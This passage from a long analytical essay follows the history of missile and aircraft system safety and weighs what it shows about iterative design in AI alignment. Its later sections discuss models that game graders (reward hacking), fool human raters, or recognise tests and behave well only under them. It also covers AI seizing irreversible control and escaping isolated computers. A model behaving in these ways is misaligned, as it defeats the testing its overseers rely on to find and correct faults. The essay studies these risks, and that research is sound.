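Engineers and managers carried the practice to NASA. George Mueller had worked on missiles at Space Technology Laboratories before he took charge of NASA's crewed space programs in September 1963. Phillips followed him and was deputy director of the Apollo program by 1964. Von Braun's engineers had intended to test the Saturn V moon rocket stage by stage, but that autumn Mueller told them to fly it complete from the first launch. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, pogo vibration shook the rocket, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third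 stage failed to restart in orbit. Engineers corrected the faults they had found, and that December astronauts rode the third Saturn V around the Moon.

Mueller replaced step-by-step testing with all-up testing, but his engineers still found faults by flying and corrected them before the next launch. The second Saturn V flight, for example, revealed faults that analysis had missed. All-up testing can show that managers trusted their ground tests, but not that they expected analysis to find every fault.

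### Where system safety appears

The index to Johnson's Air Force history has no entry for safety or system safety. It also has no main entry for reliability, which takes up much of his chapter on missiles, so the omission proves little. Johnson does use the word "safe" in that chapter, where he writes that the Air Force's long series of reviews ensured that contractors supplied safe aircraft. In both of his books, safety comes up as an aim of the older aircraft system, which, according to the standard account, learned from crashes.

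Johnson's subject also makes the omission less surprising. He set out to explain how the Air Force managed innovation, and he found configuration control more important than he had expected. A safety office that opened in 1960 and wrote its first specification in 1962 would get little attention in a chapter that mostly covers 1954 to 1961. The omission is decent evidence that safety specialists did not bring about the improvements of 1957 to 1960, but much weaker evidence about Minuteman's launch controls, which the Fletcher Committee and Bell's analysts worked on.

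Johnson and Leveson largely agree about one problem, failures at the interfaces between components, but they credit different professions with solving it. Leveson traces the Atlas and Titan losses to these interfaces, where no one engineer was responsible. In *The Secret of Apollo*, Johnson writes that many technical failures come from interfaces and that simple interfaces cause as much trouble as complex ones. For example, when German and Italian teams first joined their parts of Europe's Europa rocket, the connecting rings had different diameters. He credits the remedy to systems engineers, who by the early 1960s were writing documents that defined each interface, and to committees of the organisations on either side of it.

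He is also closer to Leveson on human error than his Atlas D figures suggest. He attributes four of the thirteen failures to personnel, but in *The Secret of Apollo* he argues that operator errors are probably better classed as errors in designing the interface between people and machines. If all four were design errors of this kind, design would account for six of the thirteen failures instead of two.

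Other historians approached the same programs through management. Johnson's notes on the origins of the missile program cite Jacob Neufeld's official Air Force history of 1990 and John Lonnquest's 1996 dissertation on Schriever and Atlas. Thomas Hughes's *Rescuing Prometheus* (1998) treats Atlas as one of four large projects that shaped systems engineering. Davis Dyer's *TRW* (1998) follows the company that grew out of Ramo-Wooldridge. A historian who studies generals, project offices or a firm will tend to find that they mattered, and is unlikely to come across a small safety staff unless it obstructed someone's work.

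Other scholars reverse the standard account's verdict on trial and error. Lenfle and Loch argue in *Lost Roots* that the projects usually cited as the origins of modern project management began with goals beyond what was then possible, and that their managers succeeded by pursuing several solutions in parallel and modifying them as they learned. The working paper behind the article, quoted in the blog post *Lost Roots of Project Management*, applies this to the Manhattan Project and the first ballistic missiles. Titan, the backup for Atlas, is an obvious example of a parallel trial. Lenfle and Loch date the turn towards control to the 1960s, when Robert McNamara reformed the Defense Department. By Johnson's dates, it began on Minuteman in 1959, before McNamara took office, and he describes McNamara as taking over Schriever's procedures to centralise control.

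Lenfle and Loch treat the missiles' eventual success as evidence for trial and error, while in the standard account the early explosions are evidence against it. Both readings are selective, since Atlas failed often and then worked. Its engineers made it work by repairing what broke, increasingly on the ground and with better records.

### The historians' witnesses

Johnson's sources also had reputations to protect. He interviewed Schriever twice in March 1999 and Simon Ramo, the co-founder of Ramo-Wooldridge, that December. Some of his documents are no more neutral. In early 1955, when Convair and other contractors were refusing to put Ramo-Wooldridge on the distribution list for required documents, Schriever told Ramo to prepare a briefing on what his firm did. The briefing became one of the earliest descriptions of systems engineering. Johnson adds that many cases of the firm catching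 contractors' mistakes are on record because both Schriever and Ramo-Wooldridge needed proof of its value. The mistakes may well have been real, but nobody had the same reason to collect cases in which the firm was wrong.

The Air Force told its own version on the program's tenth anniversary, in May 1964. Schriever says in the Air & Space Forces Association's *USAF’s Missile Program* (1964) that management had become "the pacing factor" in acquiring new weapons. The article reports that company executives across the country, whose largest customer was the Air Force, praised its approach, though they would clearly have preferred to do their own systems engineering. The same issue had a twelve-chapter history of the program. The association lists the chapters in *USAF’s Ballistic Missiles* (1964), with titles such as "The Great Awakening" and "The Rejuvenated Missile Program".

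In *The USAF Missile Program*, Butz, the magazine's technical editor, called the program a triumph of orderly engineering and said its greatest accomplishment was probably that concurrency had worked. Johnson partly blames concurrency for the technical trouble, because one design fault could also mean changes to ground equipment and crew training. Butz is right that concurrency delivered missiles quickly. The first Atlas squadron was ready in a little over five years, while the advisory committee had expected six to eight.

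Butz also interviewed two former Ramo-Wooldridge managers, Allen Donovan and Edward Doll. They defended the flight tests by noting that a new aircraft often makes hundreds of development flights, and they offered the missiles' test record, then a little over 60 percent successful, as proof of good quality control. They were more informative about the nose cone, which had to survive the heat of re-entry and whose design depended on both analysis and flight testing. Calculations showed that a blunt shape would work, but the engineers still had to fly X-17 research rockets to learn when the air flowing over it would turn turbulent.

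By the time the anniversary issue appeared, fires and explosions had destroyed three Atlas F silos, and a fourth exploded that same month. Butz's article does not mention these accidents. Writers who celebrated the program's management had a motive to leave out the accidents that safety engineers later put at the start of their own history.

Some scholarly histories also had official sponsorship. Johnson worked under a contract from the Air Force's history office, which paid for his travel and a research assistant, and Dyer wrote his book as a commissioned company history. Johnson still blamed Schriever's methods for costly failures, and Richard Hallion, the Air Force's chief historian, repeats the criticism in his foreword. Doyle's doctoral thesis, *Bernard Schriever and Early US Military Spaceflight* (2016), draws on Schriever's papers at the Library of Congress, which include unpublished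 book-length manuscripts that Schriever wrote with co-authors. By keeping his papers and drafting his own history, Schriever had some influence over what later historians would find.

### Polaris and the reputation of PERT

The best model for checking a story like this comes from the Navy's Polaris program, which quickly developed a missile that a submerged submarine could launch. Much of the credit went to the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), a planning method that the program's managers introduced in 1958.

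PERT begins with a network of tasks that shows which must finish before others can start. For each task, the people responsible estimate an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*, and the planner takes (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6 as the expected time. If a valve might take 4 weeks at best, 6 most likely and 14 at worst, the expected time is 42/6, or 7 weeks. The planner then adds up the times along every path through the network. The longest path is the critical one, because a delay to any task on it delays the whole project. If the valve needs another 3 weeks of testing, for a total of 10, and the guidance system takes 12 weeks in all, the valve can slip by 2 weeks without delaying the project.

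Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, found that PERT had protected the program from outside interference as much as it had helped anyone manage it. Laufer and Jeffrey (2014) reproduce part of his account of searching for people who had used the method, in which representatives at the plants told him it must have been someone else. Sapolsky concluded that PERT succeeded because the right people had faith in it for long enough, whether or not a working system existed. The Navy's office used its computers and coloured charts to win money and priority and to keep the auditors away. Laufer and Jeffrey also quote the later scholars Davies and Hobday, who write that PERT "was not actually used to build the system".

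The legend of PERT's success survived Sapolsky's book. Forty years later, Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, still thought it necessary to review the book in detail and give it due credit. The consulting firm Booz Allen, which the Navy had asked for help in 1957, still tells the success story on its website, in *How PERT Transformed Project Management*. In 1964 Butz had instead credited the Air Force, describing PERT as a refinement of its procedures for handling design changes. Writers sympathetic to each service wanted the credit for a method that, on Sapolsky's evidence, had done less than its reputation suggested.

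By Sapolsky's account, PERT protected Polaris from auditors, which may have helped the program finish on time. A safety program could have helped in a similarly indirect way, for instance by giving someone the standing to ask awkward questions, even if few engineers read its analyses. But a historian can't tell from the method's reputation whether it worked that way or as its advocates describe.

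Sapolsky asked whether the people who built the missile had used the method, and who gained from the belief that they had. There is fairly good evidence that missile builders used configuration control, because boards met, contracts depended on their decisions, and Johnson identifies the first Atlas that came under their authority. The evidence that it explains Minuteman's success is weaker, since Johnson also credits solid fuel, which removed the leaks, pumps and dangerous loading of liquid-fuelled missiles. There is also good evidence that fault tree analysis was used on Minuteman's launch controls, where Boeing and six other companies had contracts to use it.

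The 1962 safety specification needs the same check. The most useful evidence would be design changes that safety engineers requested and the Air Force then made. The natural place to look for them is in the requests sent to the configuration control boards.

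## Comparisons of safety outcomes

Records of design changes could show that safety engineers altered a missile, but Claim 5 also says that the systems became safer as a result. There is little evidence of this for missiles. The Air Force Safety Agency writes that the specification MIL-S-38130A let the Minuteman program "continue to prove the worth" of system safety. The agency cites C. O. Miller's paper of August 1966, but the specification dates from June of that year, so Miller can't have had any results from it to report.

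The missiles' accident records don't settle the matter either. Minuteman used solid propellant, so it could not have had the liquid-oxygen accidents that destroyed four Atlas F silos, with or without a safety program. The Air Force chose that propellant before its missile division had a safety office. The Navy's Polaris also used solid propellant and would be a closer match, but missiles face different dangers in submarines than in silos. The numerical comparisons are of aircraft, which fly often enough for accident rates to be calculated.

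### The F-4 and the F-14

The Air Force Safety Agency's handbook compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. The F-4 had no formal system safety program, while the F-14's airframe did. Through 1981 the F-4 had 9.52 material-failure accidents per 100,000 flight hours and the F-14 had 5.77, which is 39 percent fewer. The handbook includes the caveat that these figures "do not 'prove' the merit of a system safety program". The two aircraft had different contractors, generations of technology, and design and operating conditions. This part of the handbook cites a 1984 study by Miller and F. R. Frola, so the caveat probably comes from one of the discipline's founders.

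The F-14 would probably have had a better accident record than the F-4 anyway, because it entered service about a decade later and military accident rates were falling throughout that time. The handbook also gives no flight hours, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap is luck. If the F-14 had flown 200,000 hours, its rate would be based on about 12 accidents, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 3.1 to 10.5 per 100,000 hours, a range that includes the F-4's rate. If it had flown a million hours, its rate would be based on about 58 accidents, the range would narrow to between 4.4 and 7.5, and luck would be a poor explanation for the gap.

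The figures also count only accidents in which a part failed, and reliability engineers already work to prevent part failures. The figures leave out accidents like the one at the English chemical reactor, where every part worked as specified. A lower rate of material failures could therefore reflect better parts, and a good safety program could prevent many accidents outside this count.

By a conservative estimate, the Navy spent at least $110 million on 66 safety changes to the F-14 between 1973 and 1982. That is at least 22 times the roughly $5 million that the contractor's share of the aircraft's safety program cost over ten years. The Air Force Safety Agency attributes such costs to design shortfalls and treats them as savings that system safety could make. That may be right, but the F-14 had a safety program and still went through years of correction after it began flying. Its accident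 rate therefore reflects those corrections as well as the earlier analysis.

### Falling accident rates

The longer trend looks more impressive. The Air Force had over 10 Class A aircraft mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s and fewer than 2 by the late 1980s. Class A is the military's most serious mishap category, covering deaths, destroyed aircraft and very costly damage.

The choice of measure matters, because the annual cost of the losses rose over the same period from around $100 million to nearly $1 billion as the aircraft became more expensive. The roughly 50 aircraft the Air Force lost in 1989 would have equipped a fighter wing.

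A fall in the rate supports claim 5 only if system safety had time to cause it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Safety* gives a Class A rate for the whole Defense Department of about 4.3 in fiscal 1975 and 1.5 in 1995. With the Air Force's earlier figure as a rough baseline, the rate fell by about 57 percent in the twenty years to 1975 and by 65 percent in the next twenty. Most of the aircraft in service in 1975 came from designs older than MIL-STD-882 of 1969, so that standard can't explain much of the first fall. System safety may have contributed to the second, which was slightly larger in percentage terms, but these figures don't show that it did.

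Many other things also changed. The Air Force set up its Directorate of Flight Safety Research in 1950, and the Navy and Army opened safety centers in 1955 and 1957, all before the first system safety specification. Engines became more reliable, and pilots could rehearse emergencies in simulators. Design was also only part of the problem. The Air Force Safety Agency attributes about a third of the accidents to logistics and says that only some of those involved a design fault. The other two-thirds came from operations, though awkward controls and displays contributed to some of them.

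The Congressional Research Service's *Military Aviation Safety* found that accidents had declined greatly over fifty years but that progress seemed to have stagnated in the last ten. The Defense Department still had its safety standard during that time. Perhaps the easier gains had already been made, but anyone who credits system safety with the decline also has to explain the plateau.

### Hazards that engineers found on paper

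Individual cases are better evidence, because they show what a safety engineer did. The Air Force Safety Agency gives three:

- While the F-18 was in design, somebody proposed allowing a higher temperature in the ducts that carry hot compressed air from the engines. A system safety engineer persuaded the program's managers that this could start a fire. He also showed them how to avoid a similar hazard, by making sure that the shutoff valve closed when it lost power.
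- During work to fit cruise missiles to the B-52, a safety engineer noticed what would happen if the front attachment lugs released and the rear ones did not. Parts of the pylon would tear away from the wing together with the missile, and could wreck the wing and perhaps the tail.
- A safety engineer on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that if a radar circuit lost voltage, the system would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude without warning the pilot. He knew that the RF-4C and A-7D used the same system and alerted the people responsible for them. The Air Force quickly banned certain low-level missions until it had corrected the fault.

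The PAVE LOW case is the most persuasive. Two other aircraft types already carried the radar, and by this account a person reading circuit diagrams found the fault before it caused a crash. The managers also gave up missions because of it, which they wouldn't have done if they had thought the danger was imaginary. Together with the second lock on Minuteman's launch controls, the three cases show that analysis before an accident can expose real hazards and lead to changes.

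The handbook's examples don't show how often safety analysis catches hazards. They were picked to persuade program managers that safety engineers are worth their pay. The handbook doesn't count the hazards that analysts missed or the false alarms that led to expensive, unnecessary changes. An ordinary design review might also have caught the problem with the B-52's lugs. All three cases involve aircraft, so they are weak evidence of how much safety specialists did for missiles.

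### Accidents that did not happen

We couldn't work out how many aircraft the engineers saved even from a complete list of the hazards they corrected. Suppose, with invented figures, that they remove 50 hazards from a new aircraft, each with a 2 percent chance of causing one crash during the fleet's life. On average, this prevents one crash. But there is about a 36 percent chance (0.98 to the 50th power) that none of the 50 would ever have caused a crash, and neither the engineers nor their critics could know whether that was the case.

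Computer security has the same problem. Fiebig (2019) points out in *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* that a company without break-ins can't tell whether it built its systems well or was lucky. Managers therefore struggle to justify spending on security.

Prevented harm can be measured in principle. Medical researchers do it by counting illnesses in a vaccinated group and a similar unvaccinated one, even though they can't tell which vaccinated people would otherwise have fallen ill. A fair test of system safety would compare several aircraft types that had system safety programs with several that didn't, all doing similar work and at the same age. It would also need flight hours for every type, and accidents sorted by cause in the same way, including those in which nothing broke. After 1969 the Defense Department's standard applied even to small programs, which left few aircraft for the comparison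 group.

The test would also have to measure the quality of each safety program, since formal programs may involve very different amounts of safety work. The Air Force Safety Agency calls requirements "boilerplate" when they are copied from old contracts without checking that they apply, and calls a contract a "smorgasbord" when it includes every part of the standard regardless of need. Banas (1977), an engineer licensed in system safety, asked in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis whether the discipline, as practised by the Defense Department and particularly the Navy's aircraft-buying command, was a significant barrier to the use of its own techniques.

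If a program cut accidents by a fifth, a researcher would need about 350 accidents among aircraft without it and 280 among aircraft with it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 5 accidents per 100,000 hours, the aircraft without the program would have to fly 7 million hours. At its 1989 rate, the entire Air Force would have taken seven years to lose 350 aircraft.

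A safety program can be worth its cost even if its effect is too small to detect in accident rates. The contractor's part of the F-14 safety program cost less than a third of one airplane, so preventing a single crash would have repaid it more than three times over. But one fewer crash would not show up in a comparison of accident rates. Claim 5 could therefore be true for aircraft, and a good reason to hire safety engineers, even if the statistics show no effect.

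### How jetliners became reliable

Airlines improved even more than the military, without the Pentagon's system safety programs. According to Downer's *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of airline safety, commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, there would be more than 7,000 a year today.

John Downer, who teaches science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, doubts that better calculation explains the change. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that even the most rigorous assessment of a complex machine can contain undetectable errors, because tests and models never match the world exactly. By that reasoning, nobody should be able to build jetliners as reliable as those now in service.

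Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, notes that US regulators expect each safety-critical system on a jetliner to average more than a billion flight hours between failures. To show this, a single test unit would have to run without a fault for over 114,000 years. Engineers therefore test parts to a lower standard, install spares, and multiply together the parts' chances of failure, as Minuteman's analysts did. Here too, the parts may not fail independently. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a jet that swallows one in its left engine may well swallow another in its right.

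The tests are also open to doubt. Regulators check engines by firing freshly killed birds into them from a cannon, and experts still dispute how many birds to use, of which species and at what speed. Such doubts matter little for a machine that may fail once in a thousand hours. But when the claim is one failure in a billion hours, a small difference between the test and real flight can account for all of the remaining risk.

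Yet thousands of jetliners have since flown long enough to check the forecasts, which have mostly held. Downer explains this by saying that regulators don't really rely on the calculations. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, check that the new one differs little, and expect about the same from it. Manufacturers make this possible by keeping one basic design for decades. They also investigate failures exhaustively, which he calls "recursive practice", a term from the historian Edward Constant. His example is the de Havilland Comet, an early jetliner whose crashes in the 1950s exposed cracks at the corners of its windows that pressure tests had not revealed. Such specific lessons stay useful only while the design stays much the same.

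This is the slow form of fly-fix-fly, and Downer treats it as a success. Fiebig reaches a similar view from accident investigation, and credits airline safety mostly to public inquiries whose findings became binding rules. His main example is a 1960 collision over Brooklyn that repeated the conditions of one four years earlier. On this account, the slow form works once someone has the power to make everyone apply the fix.

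Airliner manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Downer says that military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than civil ones and have, almost by accident, served as an unofficial test program for the airlines. So part of the airliners' good safety record comes from the military's experience with riskier aircraft, which system safety was supposed to protect.

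### Objections to Downer

Downer's main test case is Concorde, a supersonic airliner whose shape, materials and cruising height differed from those of standard jetliners. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights before one crashed near Paris in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than ordinary jetliners. This conclusion has the same weakness as the F-14's figures. One crash in 50,000 flights is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in about 9,000 flights to one in about two million, so Concorde may have been much less reliable than other airliners or may have been unlucky.

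Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found in 2016 that many aviation engineers considered the move to composite airframes, on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner, a radical innovation. If the engineers were right, the industry can make a large change and stay safe, which weakens Downer's argument that its safety depends on small ones. Downer replies in a footnote that the engineers' view isn't the right measure, and that calling such a change radical shows how conservative they are. This makes his claim harder to refute than it should be. A better reply would be to measure design change in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and compare it with accident rates.

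Two older objections challenge the whole line of reasoning. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti wrote that engineers look for what is useful and are rarely troubled by philosophers' doubts about whether tests represent reality. Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for ordinary machines, but answers that claiming one failure in a billion hours means claiming near-certainty, which leaves no room for useful approximations.

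Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, calls analysis vital but says its usefulness runs out long before it can deliver the reliability of a jetliner. He wrote the article after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. He classes that failure and the two earlier 737 MAX crashes as avoidable, unlike accidents that no reasonable amount of checking would have prevented. Most of the Atlas F losses look avoidable by this standard, since nobody needed decades of service to learn that a misaligned oxygen connection was dangerous.

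### Whether Leveson and Downer disagree

Downer could accept Leveson's point that past accidents are a good guide for airliners because their designs change slowly. Leveson adds that system safety arose because defense and space programs kept introducing unproven technology and had few chances to learn from long experience. On this reading, Downer and Leveson describe different conditions.

Leveson and Downer differ on nuclear power. Leveson lists it with airliners among the industries that changed slowly. Downer counts only about 400 working reactors in 2011, of several basic types that varied by site, so lessons from one often don't apply to another. He thinks reactor builders have actually had to rely on tests and models, while aviation regulators only appear to. Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, well above the rate official assessments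 had predicted.

That record casts doubt on any field that substitutes analysis for experience, missiles included. Leveson can answer this objection because she distrusts the same calculations. She warns that probability estimates leave out design errors and bad management, and can make people complacent. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost because its software misread signals from the landing legs and shut down the engines. Engineers who knew enough to estimate the probability of that sequence would also have known to change the software. She wants analysts to put removing hazards well ahead of estimating the risk that remains.

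Much of Downer's point also appears in official doctrine. The Air Force Safety Agency defines "unidentified risk" as real, important and impossible to measure, and says that some of it is discovered only when a mishap occurs. Leveson writes that in forty years she has never met an engineer who believed everything could be foreseen, but she still calls system safety "very successful". Downer gives no reason to doubt that removing known hazards helps, but his argument does undermine any claim to know how safe the resulting system is.

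Missile engineers had such doubts themselves. Downer cites Donald MacKenzie's 1990 history of missile guidance, which found that people who tested US ballistic missiles were privately sceptical about what the tests implied for real use. Long service hasn't settled the question that worried the Fletcher Committee either. The public record shows no accidental Minuteman launch since the first missiles went on alert in October 1962. By the same statistical reasoning that applies to flight tests, 64 years without an accidental launch rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above one every 21 years. Minuteman's designers had specified failure probabilities many orders of magnitude smaller.

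## How the story is used in arguments about AI alignment

The story hardly ever comes up in arguments about AI alignment, and explicit uses of "fly-fix-fly" about AI appear to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026. The missile programs would seem an obvious precedent. Minuteman's engineers had to decide how far to trust a safety argument about an event that nobody could allow to happen even once, and some alignment researchers believe they face the same difficulty with advanced AI. System safety scholars inherited the story but mostly cite other accidents when they write about AI. Alignment writers who doubt that trial and correction will work take their examples from elsewhere.

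### Who mentions the missiles

Leveson (2019) comes closest to joining the two subjects in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, which is about the systems that control nuclear weapons. She says that engineers first used system theory, which treats safety as a product of how parts interact, in the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. She also criticizes software methods in which programmers start building before settling what the program must do, and calls the arguments for them "nonsensical". She rules out AI for nuclear command because she thinks nobody can justify trusting it enough.

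She credits the good record of nuclear weapons mostly to conservative engineering that kept software out of critical functions. Bomb designers relied on simple mechanical devices and three principles: isolation (keep stray electricity away from the detonators), incompatibility (make the arming signal unlike anything an accident could produce) and inoperability (make essential parts fail early in a fire). Her case against AI therefore does not rest on exploding missiles, and if she is right, AI could be unfit for nuclear command even if fly-fix-fly had worked perfectly for Atlas. She is also asking whether to put AI inside a weapon system, while alignment researchers ask whether developers can correct an AI system's aims by trial and error.

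Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has twice applied Leveson's work to AI. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, turns seven lessons from one of her books into advice for developers and regulators, beginning with the difference between reliability and safety. His recent examples include a Tesla that hit a truck in Florida in 2016 while its Autopilot was on, and a Dutch scandal in which officials using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, responds to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), whose 96 contributing experts recommended system safety engineering as a lesson from other fields. Dobbe welcomes the recommendation but notes that the executive summary omits it and that the experts dealt mainly with technical remedies.

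Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, belong to the same tradition. They discuss the space shuttle Challenger, the Therac-25 radiation machine and Boeing's 737 MAX, and trace system safety to the growing complexity of twentieth-century technology in general. They would probably not support using missiles as a warning about misaligned AI. They criticise writers who assume that AI is too novel for existing safety concepts, and they reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They see alignment as improving one component of a larger system of people, companies and machines, and they attribute accidents to that whole system.

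Two minor texts resemble the standard account in structure. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on a European Commission website, bases its argument on a point the statistician W. Edwards Deming made to Japanese executives in 1950, that inspection finds defects but doesn't prevent them. The outline of a 2025 talk by the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich puts hazard analysis before design. But Dietterich (2025) also told his audience that "Design is never finished", which is closer to what the missile programs did than the textbooks' word "replaced" is.

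### The argument over iterative design

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a detailed case against relying on trial and correction in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He writes that this method works in most technical fields. If it can align AI, he thinks humanity will probably survive without special effort, because companies will fix the faults their customers notice. He therefore argues that researchers should concentrate on situations where it fails.

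Two of these were already familiar to his readers. AI might improve so suddenly that the first system after the jump has to be right, or a system might behave well in order to deceive the people testing it. Wentworth spends more time on ordinary breakdowns. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard, so they write programs that fail silently. He thinks the same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI system's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. One system being trained to grasp a ball learned instead to hold its hand in front of the ball, so that the human observer thought it was grasping it. Such training removes only the faults that people can see.

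The loop of testing and fixing also fails when nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth gives the example of leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people for decades. A laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, argues that researchers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, agrees but says that Yudkowsky often slides from this into claiming that nothing learned before the critical try will help. Christiano rejects that claim, saying that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and try to meet standards for understanding a system's inner workings. He thinks the lack of a safe full-scale test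 makes the problem much harder for institutions, because nothing forces a company to solve it before going ahead, but makes less difference to the science.

On the other side, the computer scientist Yann LeCun compares AI with turbojets, cars and rockets. He has written that nobody simply "solves" safety for these machines, and that engineers make them dependable by continuous refinement. Rockets are closer to the missile programs than anything in Wentworth's essay, and LeCun counts them as a success for iteration. But he was writing about reliability, and Atlas had become more reliable before four Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos.

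Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, takes a more guarded position in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He expects powerful systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current models, so he thinks researchers can develop safety methods on the models they already have, and he doubts any method that shows no sign of working now. He uses aviation mostly as a warning. Modern airlines have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per distance travelled took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, and he says AI developers don't have 50 years. Airlines could also track one outcome, whether the aircraft landed safely, while a general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

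*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* builds on Wentworth's argument but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that under every alignment plan, theoretical or experimental, researchers work on a substitute for the real problem and hope the results will carry over. But developers have some control over whether they can iterate. They can take smaller steps and test stronger systems in a "bounded and survivable way", though most of the proposals would require companies and countries to compete less fiercely. Even then, the paper says, a big mistake could be fatal, and the only truly safe plan is not to build superintelligent AI.

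The main disagreement is over how likely the iterative design loop is to fail. A reader told Wentworth that iterative design may work to varying degrees, so better RLHF might be enough for survival. Wentworth replied that such in-between cases are rare enough to ignore, and put the probability that the loop fails to align artificial general intelligence close to 1. His essay gives examples of several ways the loop can fail, but they don't support so high a probability because none shows how often such failures occur.

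### From missiles to alignment, step by step

None of these writers sets out an inference from missiles to alignment, so the one below is a reconstruction that none of them has endorsed. An opponent of iterative design who had read the safety textbooks might reason as follows:

1. The missile programs relied on fly-fix-fly, and it failed.
2. They replaced it with analysis before flight.
3. The missiles became safer as a result.
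4. Advanced AI resembles missiles in the respects that mattered.
5. AI developers should therefore replace trial and correction with analysis.

The first three premises are the standard account, and the evidence for them is mixed at best. Even if all four were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a method that worked for missile circuits might not work for AI.

A narrower argument still holds. The Air Force could not wait for an accidental launch to learn what might cause one, so experts looked for the causes in advance, as the Fletcher Committee did for Minuteman. If an AI system could cause an equally unacceptable event, its developers should also look for the causes beforehand. This argument does not depend on any missile having exploded, and it doesn't imply that anyone should stop testing.

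Much therefore depends on what kind of failure an argument is about. The table compares four kinds of event.

| Event | Missile example | AI example | What people learn by trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see the failure and survive it | An Atlas D explodes after launch | A model cheats on a programming task and a tester notices | A lot, if the repair removes the cause |
| The fault stays hidden for a time | In an Atlas F silo, one switch can disable several safeguards | A model gives wrong answers that its raters find convincing | Little until the harm appears |
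| Nobody may try it | A Minuteman launches by accident | An AI system takes control and people can't reverse it | Nothing they could use in time |
| A test stands in for the real event | Engineers fire an engine while holding the missile on its pad | Testers give a model a chance to break out of an isolated computer | As much as the test resembles the event |

LeCun's examples are mostly failures that people saw and survived, while Yudkowsky is talking about an event that nobody can be allowed to try. Both could be right about their own cases and still disagree about whether the most dangerous AI failures will give a warning that people can survive.

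### Failures that developers can see

AI developers already use very fast versions of fly-fix-fly. In August 2026, Anthropic described automated researchers it had built from its model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct one alignment failure at a time. Each one searches the literature, proposes a method, trains the target model for about 30 minutes and repeats the process many times to raise the model's scores on safety benchmarks. *V&V takes on pacing the frontier* describes a similar "rewind-fix-check loop" for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

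Anthropic argues that this work is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. Wentworth's executive would make the same argument about his dashboard. Anthropic rightly treats checking whether a fix carries over to new situations as part of the work. But that check is also a measurement, and an automated researcher that improves a score for long enough may find ways to raise it without removing the fault. The first investigation of the Atlas D pad explosions missed the cause even though nobody involved was trying to please a grader.

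One large advantage of AI testing over missile testing is that trials cost far less. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of trials, testers need about 3/*p* trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The 49 Atlas D test launches from Cape Canaveral had about that chance of revealing a fault that struck one flight in 17. A million trials of an AI model would have the same chance of revealing one that occurs about once in 330,000. Developers can also run the same model again after it fails, whereas each Atlas flew only once. So the missile engineers' complaint that they could never fly enough to prove a subsystem does not apply directly to software.

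The advantage disappears if the model behaves differently during testing. For example, a hypothetical model might misbehave in 1 in 100 real opportunities, but recognise 999 out of 1,000 tests and behave well in those. In 10,000 tests, it would fail to recognise about ten, so the expected number of instances of misbehaviour would be 0.1, and there is about a 90 percent chance that the testers would see none. If they assumed that tests resembled use, they would conclude with 95 percent confidence that the model misbehaves less than once in 3,300 opportunities, when the real rate is more than thirty times higher.

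Running a million tests would produce about ten visible failures, so persistence would help in this example. But if developers then trained the model not to repeat those failures, they might teach it to behave, or they might teach it to recognise tests a little better, and either result would look like success in the next round of tests. This makes Wentworth's objection a strong one. The Atlas engineers did not face the same problem, because a repaired valve might fail again but could not learn which flights they were measuring.

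### Hazards that nobody may try

The launch-control study is the best missile precedent for people who worry that AI alignment must succeed on the first critical try. It was also unusually well suited to analysis, because the engineers had to prevent one clearly defined event and had the wiring diagrams, a list of parts and an estimate of how often each part failed. Dobbe, drawing on Leveson's framework, writes that a controller needs four things to keep a system safe, namely a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe its state and a model of how it works. Minuteman's analysts came close to having all four for the circuits.

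AI developers are in a worse position on the last two, because they can read a model's answers but can't reliably determine its aims. The *International AI Safety Report*, in Dobbe's summary, lists developers' poor understanding of how their models operate among the obstacles to managing risk. *Safe AI* (2022) gives more reasons why established safety standards don't transfer easily. Traditional safety engineering assumes that a machine behaves deterministically in a well-defined setting, that a responsible human can take over, and that engineers can completely specify and verify the correct behaviour before operation. Systems that make their own judgements and keep learning violate these assumptions.

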